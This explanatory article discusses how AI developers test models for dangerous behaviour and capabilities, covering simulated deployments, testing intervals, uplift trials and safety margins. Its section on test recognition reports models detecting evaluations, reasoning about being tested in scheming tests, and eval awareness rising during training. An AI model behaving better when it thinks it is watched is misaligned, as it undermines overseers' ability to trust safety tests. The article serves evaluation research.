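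Simulation is harder for agents because their actions depend on files, websites and other systems outside the conversation. An unreleased agent connected to the real systems could do the damage the test was meant to prevent, so OpenAI had a second AI model imitate the systems' responses. When that model had extra information, such as the original conversation and a copy of the code, an AI judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 49.5% of pairs, about as often as if it had guessed. Without that information, it did so in 11.6% of pairs.

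Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

Even with realistic queries, a simulation of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest choosing more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for this afterwards. This would apply the idea behind importance sampling to the queries instead of the responses. It wouldn't help if the new model can do things that no user of the old one had thought to ask for.

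### What if the model recognises the test?

A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested than it would with real users. Suppose it detects 99% of test queries and never misbehaves on those. If a test of 10,000 queries finds no misbehaviour, only the 100 undetected queries are informative. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of 3% on the rate of misbehaviour with real users, instead of 0.03%. If the model detects every test query, adding more won't help. Extreme-value forecasts would also fail, because the elicitation probabilities they start from would be too low.

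Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 can recognise tests by showing separate copies of the model completed conversations and asking whether each was a test or real use. The copies labelled 99–100% of conversations from conventional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated deployments. They seemed to recognise the conventional tests by obvious features such as exam-style questions.

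A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In tests for deceptive scheming, the model explicitly reasoned that it was being tested in 27% of test conversations, compared with 0.018% of real ones. If it recognised only those 27% and behaved well in all of them, the upper limit in the example would rise only from 0.03% to 0.04%. It is hard to estimate where the true effect lies between these extremes, because a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning.

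OpenAI's alignment researchers report that current models have recognised tests of their behaviour, and that this has influenced the results. Such recognition can also increase during training. In one run described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, signs of it rose from 2% at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. A developer who sees less misbehaviour as training continues therefore needs to check whether the model has improved or has learned to recognise the tests.

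### How far can a capability grow between tests?

Testing more responses doesn't protect against a capability that becomes dangerous after the test. If a capability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>Δ/*T*</sup> in Δ months. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of the tasks AI models can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, was doubling roughly every four months.

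| Interval between tests | Growth if the capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 64-fold |

The last column matters because AI models may speed up AI research itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets a danger level for this. The level is reached if a model could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress becomes twice as fast and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If task length then doubled every two months, a developer would have to halve the interval between tests to keep the same growth from one test to the next.

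These factors describe task length, and other capabilities may grow at different rates. A model that can complete programming tasks three times as long isn't necessarily three times as useful to someone making a weapon. Capabilities also tend to jump, rather than grow smoothly, when a developer trains a new model. Testing every model before release catches many of these jumps, but regular testing is still useful for models that only the developer's staff use. It can also detect when new tools and prompting techniques have made an already tested model more capable.

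### How often do developers test?

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, called for tests every three months. The company completed one round three days late because its staff were improving their methods for *elicitation*, getting a model to perform as well as it can. In October 2024, it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests, according to Anthropic (2026).

If capability doubles every four months, it grows 2.8-fold between tests six months apart, compared with 1.7-fold between tests three months apart. The longer interval may still be better if it allows more careful testing. If a rushed test makes a model seem half as capable as it is, the error equals four months of growth, more than the three months saved by testing sooner. Anthropic found that some of its tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping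 the best answer, though it judged the risk of a large underestimate to be low.

Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI policy research organisation, explains that the reports cover all publicly released models, but cover internal models only if Anthropic decides they could pose significant extra risk. Anthropic doesn't necessarily rerun every test for each report, so the reporting interval can't be compared directly with the old testing interval.

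Anthropic's policy also changes quickly. The company issued five versions between February and July 2026, and the May version revised the danger level for new chemical and biological weapons. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic says it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a danger level, and asks developers to make a strong overall argument for safety instead. This gives testers room to improve their methods, but may make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a change between two reports comes from the model or from how Anthropic assessed it.

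### When the best test takes months

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps people do something dangerous is to give only some of them AI help and compare the results. Hong and colleagues ran such a trial in laboratory biology with 153 participants between June and August 2025 and published it in February 2026. On the main measure, 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

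These percentages correspond to about four people in one group and five in the other, so the result is very uncertain. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the two success rates, which means AI help could have reduced the success rate by more than three quarters or almost tripled it. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%, the trial would have needed about 630 participants, four times as many as it had. A task that more participants could complete would also have given more information, but it might have been less relevant to the danger.

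By the time the results appeared, the models in the trial were out of date. Anthropic published a risk report on its newer Claude Opus 4.6 that same month. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months, it would have quadrupled in the eight months between the start of the trial and its publication. A slow test that finds a danger is still useful, since newer models are usually at least as capable. But if the test finds none, the result may not apply to newer models.

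### Cheap tests and safety margins

A developer can't run a trial like this for every model, and the square-root rule implies that expensive tests should be run less often than cheap ones. A cheap *proxy test*, such as a set of exam questions, can show when the expensive one is needed. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* followed a preliminary assessment with a comprehensive one in this way. This works like two-stage screening of AI traffic, except that the first test must flag a model early enough for the second to finish.

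Suppose the proxy test runs every month and the expensive trial takes eight months. In the worst case, the capability passes the proxy's trigger just after a monthly test, so nine months go by before the trial's results arrive. A capability that doubles every four months grows by a factor of 2<sup>9/4</sup>, or about 4.8, in that time. The proxy should therefore trigger the trial when the capability is at about a fifth of the danger level. If the developer could finish the trial in one month, the trigger could be at about 70% of the danger level.

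This *safety margin* can also replace frequent testing. A developer that tests every six months and takes precautions at a third of the danger level is about as well protected as one that tests every month and takes precautions at four fifths of it. With a wide margin, however, the developer restricts or delays some models that are not yet dangerous.

A margin works only if the developer can predict how capabilities will grow. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold margin, measured by how much a model had been scaled up. If the margin had been in task length instead, it would have covered about ten months of growth at the current rate. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, because its methods could not predict growth confidently. It relied on rough predictions and considered the risk small as long as capabilities improved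 smoothly, but a sudden jump could exceed the margin.

### Tests that have reached their ceiling

A margin also requires a test that works at the level where the developer wants to act. METR, which measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, said in May 2026 that its results above 16 hours were unreliable with its current set of tasks. Those tasks can show that a model has passed 16 hours, but not by how much.

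Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous once it can complete tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every four months and the developer tests every six months, it should act at about 14 hours, which METR's tasks can still measure. If it tested every three months, it could in theory wait until 24 hours. But the tasks can't reliably distinguish 24 hours from 40, so the developer would have to act at 16 hours, the limit of what they can reliably measure, and would gain little from testing more often. Adding longer tasks would raise this limit, but this is slow if skilled people have to complete each task to establish how long it takes.

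Anthropic faced a similar problem with its danger level for AI research. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the level then in force, but said that the level was becoming hard to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had reached the level. This precaution doesn't depend on a precise measurement, though Anthropic still has to judge which models are clearly more capable.
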